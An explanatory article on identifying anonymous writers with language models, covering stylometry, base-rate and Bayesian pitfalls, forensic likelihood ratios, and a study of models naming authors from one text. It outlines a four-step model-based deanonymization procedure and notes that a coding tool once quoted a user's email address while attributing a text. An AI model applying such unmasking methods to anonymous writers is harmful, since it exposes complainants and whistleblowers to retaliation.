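# Identifying anonymous writers with language models: evidence from style, content and access logs

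## What it takes to identify an anonymous writer

Authorship identification means finding out who wrote an anonymous text. Literary scholars use it on disputed plays and essays, and investigators use it on harassing messages and doubtful suicide notes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made parts of the work quick and cheap enough for people with no training. An employer, for example, might use one to find out which employee wrote an unsigned complaint.

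Suppose that a company of 500 people runs an internal forum on which staff may post without a name, and that this invented post appears one night:

> Management told us on Tuesday that the depot move is "still under review". It isn't. I've seen the lease, and it's signed. This is the third site in two years where the landlord knew before we did – and whilst the people upstairs practise looking surprised, some of us have kids to get into new schools by September.

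The company can try four things with these 57 words. One is attribution, which means naming the author, with or without a list of candidates (the candidate pool). *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) separates the closed version of the task, where the author is certainly in the pool, from the open version, where the author may be someone else.

Verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. For example, the company might suspect someone in the property team and compare the post with a memo that person signed. Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013), in *Authorship Attribution*, call the short-text form of this task the "fundamental problem" of the field. The description makes sense because anyone who could solve it reliably could also search for an anonymous writer by checking each person on the staff list in turn.

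Attribute inference, which older papers call profiling, means guessing facts about the writer. The forum poster in this example is probably a parent, has probably worked at the company for two years or more, and uses British spelling. Account matching means deciding whether two accounts belong to the same person. Someone with a nickname on an outside review site may also have complained about landlords hearing the news before staff, and may have mentioned a job title there. If the two accounts match, the company has a job title for the forum poster.

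In practice, investigators combine these tasks. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe unmasking an online account as profiling followed by matching. The approach depends largely on how many candidates the investigator starts with. In an earlier survey, *Computational methods in authorship attribution* (2009), Koppel and two coauthors pointed out that an investigator with no candidates can only profile, while one with a single suspect needs to verify whether that person wrote the text. An investigator with thousands of candidates and only a short writing sample from each faces a needle-in-a-haystack problem.

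### Style, disclosures and records

The wording of the post gives some clues: "whilst", the verb "practise" with an s, the spaced dash, the clipped "It isn't." Its content gives others. The writer heard Tuesday's announcement, claims to have seen a signed lease, remembers two earlier sites and has children who must change schools. Records around the post can also provide clues, whatever its wording. The forum's server may have stored the account or network address behind it. The document system may keep an access log, a record of who opened, printed, copied or posted something, and when. That log might show that eleven people opened the lease.

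These clues fail in different ways. The word "whilst" is too common to identify a writer by itself. The writer may have heard about the lease from a colleague and never opened the file, and a careful writer can change a detail to mislead. A log shows who opened a document, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, later complained about it.

A language model that has to name an author uses both the style of the text and what it reveals about the writer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, print a model's explanation of how it correctly named the writer of a journal review. The model cited two clues from the content, which were the reviewer's description of their own field and a specialist's reading of the research on income and wellbeing. It also cited one clue from the style, British spelling combined with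 faintly non-native syntax.

### Measuring style

Stylometry is the measurement of writing habits, such as word choice and punctuation, to identify who wrote a text. In an early attempt, *The Characteristic Curves of Composition* (1887), the physicist T. C. Mendenhall counted the words of each length in every thousand words of Dickens, Thackeray and John Stuart Mill. He plotted the counts as curves, which he compared to the spectrum a chemist uses to recognise an element. Mendenhall was surprised to find that Mill used more two-letter words than either novelist, because Mill used so many prepositions. He liked the method because writers are unaware of such habits and so don't try to hide them. He wrote that clearly different curves are good evidence against a common author, but that matching curves prove less, since two people may happen to share one. He also thought a dependable curve would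 take a hundred thousand words.

The classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787–88 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison each claimed to have written the same twelve. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace (1963) could not tell the two men apart by sentence length, which averaged 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Words like "war" were misleading because their use depends on the topic. Mosteller and Wallace therefore turned to function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that writers need on any topic. Writers use these largely unconsciously, as Stamatatos (2008) notes in *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*. The best single word was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in a thousand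 words and Madison about once in six thousand.

The strength of such a habit as evidence depends on the length of the text. If a writer uses a word at a steady average rate, and the uses fall at random, the chance that a text contains none is e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the expected number of uses in that text. In a 2,000-word essay by Hamilton, λ for "upon" is 6, and the chance of finding none is about 0.25%. For Madison, λ is one third and the chance is 72%. The absence of "upon" is therefore almost 300 times as likely in an essay of that length by Madison as in one by Hamilton. In a 57-word forum post, the chances would be 84% for Hamilton and 99% for Madison, so the absence of the best marker word in the study would be almost no evidence of which of them wrote it.

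Many words cluster more than this simple model predicts, so Mosteller and Wallace also used a second model, which lets a writer's rate of using a word vary from text to text and gives smaller odds. They combined the evidence from 30 words and attributed all twelve papers to Madison. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, where the adjusted odds were 80 to 1 in Madison's favor.

Mosteller and Wallace also told readers not to take the odds at face value, since no such model covers the possibility that one man heavily revised the other's draft. *Time* magazine raised the same worry when it reported the result, asking whether Hamilton might have written the papers and Madison crossed out "upon". Mosteller and Wallace thought heavy revision unlikely, because an editor would have had to change the rates of many common words to match Madison's. Small edits did affect some of the words used as evidence,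 though. One disputed paper contained two uses of "whilst", a word typical of Madison, but Hamilton had added one of them while preparing a later edition.

The conditions were favourable in any case: there were only two candidates, about a hundred texts of known authorship, and disputed essays mostly between 1,000 and 3,000 words long. The two statisticians left open the question of how to choose one author from among many.

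Later researchers also measured punctuation, spelling mistakes, and short runs of characters, which are less affected by typing errors than whole words are. Stamatatos cites an estimate of nearly 1,000 different measures by the late 1990s. But researchers often tested their methods on works whose true author nobody knew, so they could not work out how often the methods were right. Courts accepted one technique, CUSUM, as expert evidence, although researchers in the field judged it generally unreliable.

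### What a language model adds

Earlier attempts to unmask people in bulk needed data already organized in columns. In the best-known case, which Lermen and colleagues take as their baseline, researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to ratings on public profiles on the film site IMDb. A language model can work directly from unstructured text such as a forum post and list the clues to the writer's identity, including clues that no one would have thought to record in a column. Huang and colleagues, who in 2024 still considered this use of the models underexplored, pointed to further gains over the previous generation of methods. Language models handle shorter texts, need no retraining for each new kind of writing, and can explain their answers in ordinary language.

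Models can also identify a writer from memory, because their training data includes much of what people have published under their own names or usernames. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text, with no candidate list, writing samples or web access, and the strongest models often named the author. This ability depends on familiarity, the model's own rating of how well it knows a person when given only their name or username.

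The last change is in cost. Lermen and colleagues built a four-step procedure. First, a model extracts identifying details from each account, such as interests, places, job history and turns of phrase. The procedure then converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and retrieves the closest matches from thousands of candidates. Next, a model reasons through this shortlist and picks the best match, if there is one. Finally, it attaches a confidence score, and the investigator sets a cut-off below which the procedure gives no name. In a separate test, the same researchers let a model search the open web for the person behind each profile, at $1 to $4 per profile. They do not think the models notice anything that a skilled human investigator would miss. Most people used to be protected because identifying them took an investigator hours of work,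 which is no longer necessary.

### What an employer has, and what it lacks

Koppel and colleagues describe the easy case of attribution as one with a few candidates, plenty of writing by each, and a reasonably long anonymous text. Real investigations tend to involve thousands of candidates, little writing by each, a short anonymous text, and no guarantee that the author is among the candidates. An employer trying to identify an anonymous writer faces a case somewhere between these two.

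An employer starts with a staff list, whereas an outsider, such as a journalist or a stalker, may have to consider anyone on the internet. According to Lermen and colleagues, the difficulty of a match depends on the size of the candidate pool and the chance that it includes the right person. For a forum behind a company login, the employer's pool is smaller and more likely to include the author. The employer has much less of an advantage when the post is on an outside review site, where the author may be a former employee, a contractor or somebody who never worked for the company.

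The employer also has signed emails and chat messages from nearly everyone on the list, as well as the access logs. It can learn more from the disclosures than a stranger can, because it knows who attended Tuesday's meeting and who has children.

An employer may have no public writing by most of its staff. A model can recognise a prolific blogger or a well-known researcher from its training data, but not a depot planner who has published nothing. Desai and colleagues found that models almost never name writers who are unfamiliar to them. To identify such people, the employer has to supply the writing samples itself.

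Work emails are awkward samples for identifying an anonymous forum writer because people write differently to clients than they do on a forum, and a difference in occasion can look like a difference in author. Koppel and colleagues demonstrate this problem with Nathaniel Hawthorne. Software could distinguish *The House of the Seven Gables* from his other writing with more than 98% accuracy, so a naive test would have wrongly indicated a different author. But only a small number of features separated it from *The Scarlet Letter*, among them "he" and "she", which appear in different proportions in the two books. To address this, the researchers removed the most distinguishing words in stages and checked whether the software could still tell the texts apart. This method works on books but fails on short documents.

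### Counting right and wrong names

In an invented example, the company tries a method on 100 anonymous posts and later learns who wrote each one. Current staff wrote 80. Former employees whose logins still worked wrote the other 20, and their names are not on the list of 500. For each post, the method either gives one name or abstains by reporting that it can't identify the author.

| | Right person named | Wrong person named | Abstained | Total |
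|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author on the staff list | 40 | 6 | 34 | 80 |
| Author not on the list | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| All posts | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the names a method gives that are correct. If a method gives 50 names and 40 are correct, its precision is 80%. Recall is the share of authors who could be found that the method names correctly. If 80 authors could be found, the same method's recall is 40 out of 80, or 50%. When a study makes a model name someone every time and every author can be found, precision and recall both equal accuracy.

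Abstaining is the only correct answer for the 20 posts by former employees, and it also lets an investigator trade recall for precision. Koppel and colleagues' method for large candidate pools repeats its comparison a hundred times, using a random 40% of the textual features each time, and counts how often each candidate comes out closest. If no candidate comes out closest often enough, the method returns "Don't Know". With a stricter cut-off, the company's method might give only 25 names, 24 of them right, which would raise precision to 96% and lower recall to 30%.

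Calibration is how closely a method's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the method in the table attached 90% confidence to each of its 50 names, it was overconfident, because an employer who believed that figure would expect five wrong names, and ten were wrong.

The false-positive rate is the share of non-authors that a method wrongly flags. Each post has 499 or 500 non-authors on the staff list, which makes 49,920 chances of a false accusation across the 100 posts. The method made ten false accusations, a rate of 0.02%. A software vendor could truthfully advertise that rate even though one in five of the employees named had not written the post. The two figures differ so much because of the base rate, the probability before any test that a given person is the author, which is very low for almost everybody on a list of 500.

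## How much evidence singles out one employee

When the base rate is low, even an accurate test can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a firm has 2,000 employees, exactly one of whom wrote an anonymous post, and it uses a style test to compare the post with signed writing by every employee. The test flags the real author 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 20 of the 1,999 innocent employees. The firm ends up with about 21 names, at most one of which is right. Over many such searches, only about 4% of the flags would be correct.

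### Bayes' rule on a staff list

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. Let A mean that a particular employee is the author, and F that the test flags that employee. P(A) is the base rate, here 1 in 2,000. P(F | A) is the probability that the test flags the employee if they are the author.

For a correct flag, the employee must have written the post and the test must flag them, which has probability P(F | A) × P(A). A wrong flag has probability P(F | not A) × P(not A). The chance that a flag is right is the probability of a correct flag divided by the probability of any flag:

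P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) / [P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)]

With the firm's numbers, the probability of a correct flag is 0.9 × 0.0005 = 0.00045, and the probability of a wrong one is 0.01 × 0.9995 = 0.009995. The chance that a given flag is correct is therefore 0.00045 / 0.010445, or 4.3%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Dividing the formula for A by the matching formula for "not A" cancels the denominator and leaves:

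odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the employee wrote the post than if they did not. Here it is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is the author are 1 to 1,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, which raises them to only about 1 to 22.

The firm would need a likelihood ratio of about 2,000 to reach even odds that it had the right employee, and about 38,000 to be 95% sure. To reach the higher ratio, a test that catches 90% of authors would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 42,000. The firm could not confirm an error rate that low by trying the test on its own staff.

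Statisticians call this the island problem. *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) describes a version in which someone has committed a crime on an island with N + 1 inhabitants, and an investigator finds an inhabitant who shares a trait, such as a DNA profile, with the culprit. If every islander is equally suspect at first, and a fraction p of innocent people have the trait, the probability that this inhabitant is guilty is 1 / (1 + Np). For 2,000 employees and a style test that always matches the author but also matches 1% of other employees, the probability that a matched employee is the author is 4.8%. If the test missed the author 10% of the time, the probability would be only slightly lower, at 4.3%.

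The same paper objects to giving each islander a probability of guilt when the only evidence against them is that they live there. It instead assigns full belief to someone in the group being guilty and no belief to any particular individual being guilty, which leads to different answers. *Forensic identification* (2012) considers that the trait may be more common in some parts of the population than in others. Both points matter to an employer, because staff are not equally likely to have complained about a depot lease, and the property team is more likely than the canteen staff to write about leases in the same terms as the complaint.

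The same arithmetic applies when the US government screens its employees with lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a hypothetical example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than any real one. If examiners set it to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and 1,598 of them are loyal. If they raise the threshold for failing so that only 41 people fail, eight of the 10 spies pass.

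The base rate mattered more in these calculations than the test's accuracy or the setting. In another of the National Research Council's examples, a failed polygraph test is right 81% of the time among criminal suspects who have a 50% chance of being guilty, but only 0.4% of the time when one person in 1,000 is guilty. Doctors can screen for rare diseases because they usually have a more accurate follow-up test, but polygraph screening has none. The National Research Council therefore advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against an employee.

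### Narrowing the pool first

An employer can raise the base rate by using records to shorten the list of candidates before it tests anyone's style. Suppose the access logs cut the pool to 12 people, and the author is certainly one of them. The same test now has a 0.9 probability of flagging the author, and it flags an average of 0.11 innocent people (11 × 0.01). About 89% of its flags would be correct (0.9 / 1.01).

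Two of the assumptions behind that figure are doubtful. The author may never have opened the lease, so suppose there is only a 70% chance the author is among the 12. Close colleagues also share jargon, so suppose the test wrongly flags 10% of them. In 100 such investigations, the author would be in the pool 70 times, and the test would flag the author in 63 of those. It would also make 77 wrong flags in those 70 investigations (70 × 11 × 0.1) and 36 in the other 30 (30 × 12 × 0.1). Only 63 of the 176 flags, or 36%, would be right.

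| People tested | Chance that the author is among them | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 1% | 4% |
| 12 | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| 12 | 70% | 1% | 85% |
| 12 | 100% | 10% | 45% |
| 12 | 70% | 10% | 36% |

Most of the fall from 89% comes from the shared jargon, which cuts the likelihood ratio from 90 to 9. An employer that relies on an error rate measured on strangers would miss this effect.

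The percentages are averages across all flags. If the employer tests all 12 people and the test flags exactly one, the evidence against that person is somewhat stronger, because the test did not flag the other 11. Under the assumptions in the last row, and if wrong flags are independent of each other, that person has a 59% chance of being the author.

### When the author may not be on the list

Many systems do not flag people one by one. They take a post and either give one name or abstain. Lermen and colleagues derive a formula for the precision of such a system, which depends on four quantities:

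- π is the probability, before the search, that the author is in the pool.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the same as recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of posts by authors in the pool for which the system names the wrong person.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of posts by authors outside the pool for which the system names anyone at all.

The formula is:

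precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

The numerator is the proportion of all posts that get the correct name. The denominator adds the proportions that get a wrong name, either because one person in the pool is mistaken for another or because the post's author is not in the pool. In the earlier invented example of 100 posts, π was 0.8, TPR 0.5, FMR 0.075 and FPIR 0.2. The formula gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.06 + 0.04), which is the 80% precision found by counting.

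The web-search test by Lermen and colleagues used real data from 338 profiles on the technology forum Hacker News. The model named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, so TPR was 0.669 and FMR was 0.074. Everyone in the test had an identity that the model could in principle find, so π was 1 and precision was 90%.

The test could not measure FPIR because every writer in it had a correct match to find. Suppose FPIR is 0.20, close to the rate at which the model gave a wrong name when it failed to find the right one (25 times out of 112). If 70% of posts come from people on the employer's list (π = 0.7), precision is 0.468 / (0.468 + 0.052 + 0.060), or 81%. On an outside review site, where perhaps one post in ten comes from someone on the list (π = 0.1), precision falls to 26% because more posts have no correct match, even though the system's error rates are the same.

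A stricter cut-off can offset this by making the system abstain more often. In a separate experiment on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that a model-based method could still find at least 9% of matchable users at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match. By the formula, FPIR would have to be below about one in 90,000 for this, even with perfect recall. The experiment included only about 5,000 accounts without a match, so the method must have named nobody for any of them. But zero errors in 5,000 accounts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 in 10,000, at which precision would be between 1% and 2%.

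The worst case is a forced choice, in which the system must always name someone on the list. FPIR is then 1, and every post by a listed author gets either the right name or a wrong one, so precision equals π × TPR. If there is a 70% chance that the author is among the 12 and the system picks the author 90% of the time when it can, precision is 63%. Even a perfect system could not exceed 70%. Showing a percentage beside the name does not help if the 12 people's percentages must add up to 100%, because someone will get the highest one even when a thirteenth person wrote the post.

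In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022), Grant offers a draft checklist under which linguists would settle, before accepting a case, whether the set of candidates is truly closed and who is responsible for providing the evidence that it is. In a workplace, that evidence would have to rule out a colleague who heard the news second-hand.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In the firm of 2,000, a person flagged by the style test has a 96% chance of being innocent, even though the test flags only 1% of innocent people. A manager who concludes from the 1% figure that the flagged person is 99% likely to be guilty has committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The fallacy is to mistake the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent for the probability that they are innocent given the evidence.

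Experts have made the same mistake in court. According to The Open University, a DNA expert in the English rape case *R v Deen* put the probability of a positive test at 1 in 3 million, then concluded that the likelihood of the DNA coming from anyone but the defendant was the same. In a population of 60 million, however, about 20 people would match such a profile by chance. The judge adopted the error, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* reports that lawyers then found the fallacy in other cases, and that appeal courts overturned further convictions that rested mainly on DNA.

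The Court of Appeal explained the fallacy again in 1996. The summary in *Regina v Doheny, Adams* quotes Lord Justice Phillips as saying that the significance of DNA evidence depends "critically upon what else is known about the suspect", such as whether he has a convincing alibi. In an anonymous-post case, investigators might also know that the flagged employee was on leave without a laptop, or that they had opened the lease an hour before the post appeared.

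*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) points out that defence lawyers also misuse these probabilities. A flagged employee could correctly say that the test also flagged about 20 innocent colleagues, but would be wrong to conclude that the flag means nothing. It raised the probability that the employee was the writer from 0.05% to 4%, and separate evidence could raise it further.

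### Clues that are not independent

Investigators often combine clues by multiplying their frequencies. This is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that a person who fits one is no more or less likely to fit the other. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 employees write "whilst" and 200 spell the verb "practise" with an s. Multiplying 10% by 10% suggests that 1% of staff, or 20 people, do both. But people who went to school in Britain tend to have both habits. Suppose 160 of the 200 who write "whilst" also write "practise". The correct calculation is then the frequency of "whilst" (10%) times the frequency of "practise" among people who write "whilst" (80%), which gives 8% of staff, or 160 people.

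In 1968 the Supreme Court of California reversed a robbery conviction because a mathematics instructor had testified about multiplying probabilities without accounting for how one characteristic can make another more likely.

Clues from content and from records can overlap too. Someone on the property team is likely to have opened the lease, to remember the last two moves and to write about landlords, so all three clues may follow from the person's job. A second language model that picks the same employee may add little evidence, since it may be relying on the same words as the first.

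Pieces of evidence can also become dependent when investigators know too much about the case. Grant describes an experiment in which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners prints from their own past cases, along with a story about where the prints came from. The examiners contradicted their original conclusions two-thirds of the time. If a manager tells an analyst, or a language model, which employee opened the lease, the opinion on style may partly reflect the log, and the employer will count the log twice. To prevent this, Grant splits the work between a case manager, who knows the background, and an analyst, who lists the distinctive features of each candidate's known writing before seeing the disputed text.

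### Likelihood ratios in forensic linguistics

Forensic linguists can avoid several of these mistakes by reporting a likelihood ratio instead of a match. The ratio is the probability of the text's features if the suspect wrote it, divided by their probability if someone else did. As Grant explains, a feature that fits the suspect is weak evidence if it is also common among other people. An analyst therefore has to show that the suspect uses a feature consistently and that it is distinctive.

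The likelihood ratio depends on who else might have written the post. One property manager may be 90 times as likely as a random employee to write a post full of lease terminology, but only nine times as likely as a colleague on the property team. The second comparison is the useful one if the author is probably on that team.

The expert supplies only the likelihood ratio. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes the forensic scientist's job as estimating the strength of the evidence, and *Forensic identification* leaves the odds before and after the evidence to the court. A linguist examining an anonymous post would not need to know who had opened the lease. The employer would have to combine the linguist's ratio with the access logs, and would need some idea of how much the two kinds of evidence overlap.

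*Strength of forensic text comparison evidence from stylometric features* calculated likelihood ratios for real chat messages by 115 authors, in samples of 500 to 2,500 words. But as of 2022, Grant knew of no reported casework in which a forensic linguist had expressed textual evidence as a numerical likelihood ratio. One obstacle is that it is hard to define a relevant population, let alone collect statistics on how its members write. Another is that people misinterpret the ratios. Grant cites research in which judges and forensic scientists understood them poorly, and mock jurors tended to treat weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence.

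The numbers can also be badly inflated. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) studies a method called LambdaG, which first replaces most topic words with labels for their part of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then measures how much more predictable each word or label is from the suspect's known writing than from other people's, and adds up the results on a logarithmic scale. A score of 4 means the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did. Many of the raw scores were between 50 and 100, and one exceeded 3,300.

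Barlow and colleagues blame the assumption that each word is independent evidence. A writer who has used a phrase once is likely to use it again, so the repetition should count for less. The assumption also makes LambdaG vulnerable to imitation. In one criminal case, a man impersonating his wife copied her frequent use of semicolons and used more than she did. LambdaG would have counted each semicolon as further evidence that she was the author.

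The usual remedy is to calibrate the scores on pairs of texts that resemble the case and whose authorship is known. An employer would ideally use anonymous posts by known authors, but it is unlikely to have them. With only 40 calibration pairs from a company's emails, the corrected ratios were sometimes worse than no evidence at all. Barlow and colleagues also tried two simpler corrections that need no calibration pairs. One divides the score by the square root of the text's length. The other multiplies it by the share of words in the text that occur only once, and did better than standard calibration in about 45% of tests.

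Short texts still limited how much any of these corrections could help. The researchers scored performance on a measure where 0 is ideal and 1 means the ratios are uninformative. The best results were close to 0 with thousands of words of company email on each side, but all three approaches scored above 0.9 on text messages with only about 100 words of known writing. An employer usually has far more known writing than that, but the shortest disputed texts in the study were also about 100 words long, and the post about the depot has only 57.

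## Experiments in which a model names the author from one text

The methods that produce likelihood ratios need samples of a suspect's known writing. Desai and colleagues measured how often a language model can name the author from memory, without such samples. They used 18,677 texts and gave each model one text at a time, with no list of candidates or web access.

### How the study guarded against memorization

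If a model was trained on a text with the author's name attached, a correct answer might show only that the model had memorized who wrote it. Desai and colleagues therefore used only texts that were private or very recent.

The private texts are peer reviews, the anonymous reports that researchers write on each other's papers. Most of them, 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people, come from the 2020 edition of ICML, a machine-learning conference that never published the reviews or revealed who wrote each one. Coauthor Hal Daumé III had been program co-chair of the conference and ran this part of the study alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Four of the paper's coauthors and two doctoral students contributed another 398 reviews they had written.

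The recent texts are 1,559 signed reviews from journals that publish them, 120 research papers on language technology, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments. They all appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so that model cannot have been trained on them. The guarantee is slightly weaker for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, which came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts. Its main training data ends in June 2026, but later stages of training can add newer text. Memorization is still unlikely to explain its results, because it did better on the private reviews than on the public comments and stories.

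The researchers removed bylines and other direct clues but left indirect ones, such as a reviewer citing their own work. They kept Reddit comments only if they had at least 200 words of the user's own text and didn't contain the username or link to a personal page. They avoided chat apps in nearly all tests because, in an early run, a Claude programming tool had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person wrote.

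Each model had to give a name, the clues behind it and a confidence between 0 and 1. The instructions were to give a best answer even at low confidence, so the models rarely abstained and the results are close to those of a forced choice.

### Results by model and kind of text

The table shows how often each model named the right person, leaving out the few refusals.

| Kind of text | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
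|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Reviews by the six volunteers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

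A random guess among the 3,342 ICML reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time, so even the weakest model did far better than chance. Some of the scoring was lenient. ICML answers could abbreviate first names and omit middle names, and Fable's rate falls from 55.5% to 50.2% if the name must match exactly. For research papers, naming any coauthor counted as correct. On Reddit, the right answer was a username, which may not lead to a real name.

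The ICML reviews matter most because they come from so many people. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) discussed an earlier version of the study, in which the only private texts were by the six volunteers. The volunteers study language models for a living, which might have made them unusually easy to recognise, but Fable did almost exactly as well on thousands of other reviewers, although they were also machine learning researchers.

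The figures for journal reviews are low because many of the reviews appear to be AI-written. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, labelled about half of them as AI-written, and no model named the author of more than 4% of that half. Fable named the author of 39% of the rest. Its rate reached 78% on reviews for the *Nature* family of journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent.

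Counting texts rather than people also overstates the risk to the average person, because the most active Reddit users contributed the most comments and were the easiest to identify. Fable gave the right username for 31% of the comments but identified only 26% of the users at least once.

### Whether the topic gives the author away

A model might name the author of a paper simply by knowing who works on the subject. To test this, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the topics of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on each. It named a real coauthor for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it named a real coauthor for 76%. Much of the success with papers therefore comes from the topic.

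The result was very different for reviews, where Opus identified the reviewer 28% of the time from the review itself but 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review. Knowing the field is not enough to identify the reviewer, because many people could have reviewed the paper. Similarly, knowing that a forum post is about a depot move is not enough to identify its author, because dozens of colleagues might have written it.

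This comparison doesn't isolate style, since a review also contains its writer's opinions, technical knowledge and favourite references. Fable's answers for the ICML reviews were more likely to be right when its explanations mentioned references to earlier work, and more likely to be wrong when they mentioned the layout of the review or the rating form, which every reviewer shares.

A reviewer's references to their own papers are an especially strong clue. Only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews contained such a reference, but Fable named the reviewer in 80% of these, compared with 17% of the others. An employee might reveal their identity in the same way by mentioning a proposal they once signed.

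### Which writers a model can name

The best predictor of success was a model's rating of its own familiarity with the person. Desai and colleagues asked each model for this rating twice, on a scale from 0 (doesn't know them) to 3 (knows them very well), and took the average.

Fable named the author of 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. Opus named the author of 92% of the stories by writers it labeled very familiar, 20% of those by writers it labeled moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by writers it labeled unfamiliar.

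Activity on Reddit showed a similar pattern. The researchers counted each user's posts and comments in the same subreddit (a forum within Reddit) over a year.

| Posts and comments in a year | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| Over 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

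Accuracy also depended on the subject. Fable identified who wrote 79% of the comments in a forum on the programming language C++, but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may include more discussions about programming in their training data because these make the models better at coding. If so, a software engineer is easier to identify than an accountant who posts just as much.

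Among the ICML reviewers, professional standing only weakly predicted Fable's success. The correlation was 0.11 with a person's number of citations and 0.13 with their number of papers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was higher, at 0.31, with how often the person's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text.

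A model can identify an author even after giving them a low familiarity rating. Of Gemini 4 Argon's 126 correct answers on Reddit, 70 concerned accounts that it had rated below 1.5. It had rated so many accounts this low that the 70 correct answers covered only 6% of the comments from them. If a chatbot tells someone that it doesn't know who they are, their risk of being identified is therefore low but not zero.

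### Length and effort

Fable identified authors more often from longer texts. It named the author of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though there were only about 30 of each. Among the volunteers' reviews, it named the author of 68% of the ordinary ones but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter. Two people wrote all of the meta-reviews, so some of that gap may come from the authors rather than the length. The shortest Reddit comments in the study were more than three times as long as the 57-word post about the depot.

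The models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much work they do before answering. Desai and colleagues varied it on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Fable named about 90% of the accounts it had extensive knowledge of at every setting. For accounts it had a little knowledge of, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest, although this group contained only 19 accounts. For accounts it had no knowledge of, its accuracy was 0% at every setting except the highest, where it was 8%.

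Fable ran one step below its highest setting in the main tests, so an investigator who paid for more computation could expect somewhat better results than the main table shows, mostly on people who have written a modest amount online.

### How far to trust a confident answer

The models' stated confidence helps an investigator tell which answers are right, but far more for some models than for others. Without a way to tell, a model that is right 31% of the time would be of little use to the investigator. The figures below cover the four sets of public texts.

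| Model | Right, all answers | Average stated confidence | Share of answers at 25% confidence or more | Right among those | Wrong at 80% confidence or more, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27% | 17% | 25% | 87% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 15% | 18% | 76% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15% | 22% | 27% | 53% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11% | 14% | 16% | 52% | 1.3% |
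| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 72% | 7% | 5.1% |

Suppose an investigator uses Fable and ignores every answer below 25% confidence. A quarter of the answers remain, and 87% of those are right. The investigator then has the correct name for about 22% of all texts (0.25 × 0.87), compared with 27% without the cutoff. The cutoff removes only a fifth of the correct names but nearly all of the wrong ones. Only about 7% of the discarded answers were right.

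Fable is underconfident, so an answer it gives with 25% confidence is more reliable than it sounds. DeepSeek is badly overconfident. It gave at least 25% confidence to most of its answers, and 93% of those were wrong. A manager used to one model's percentages would misread another's.

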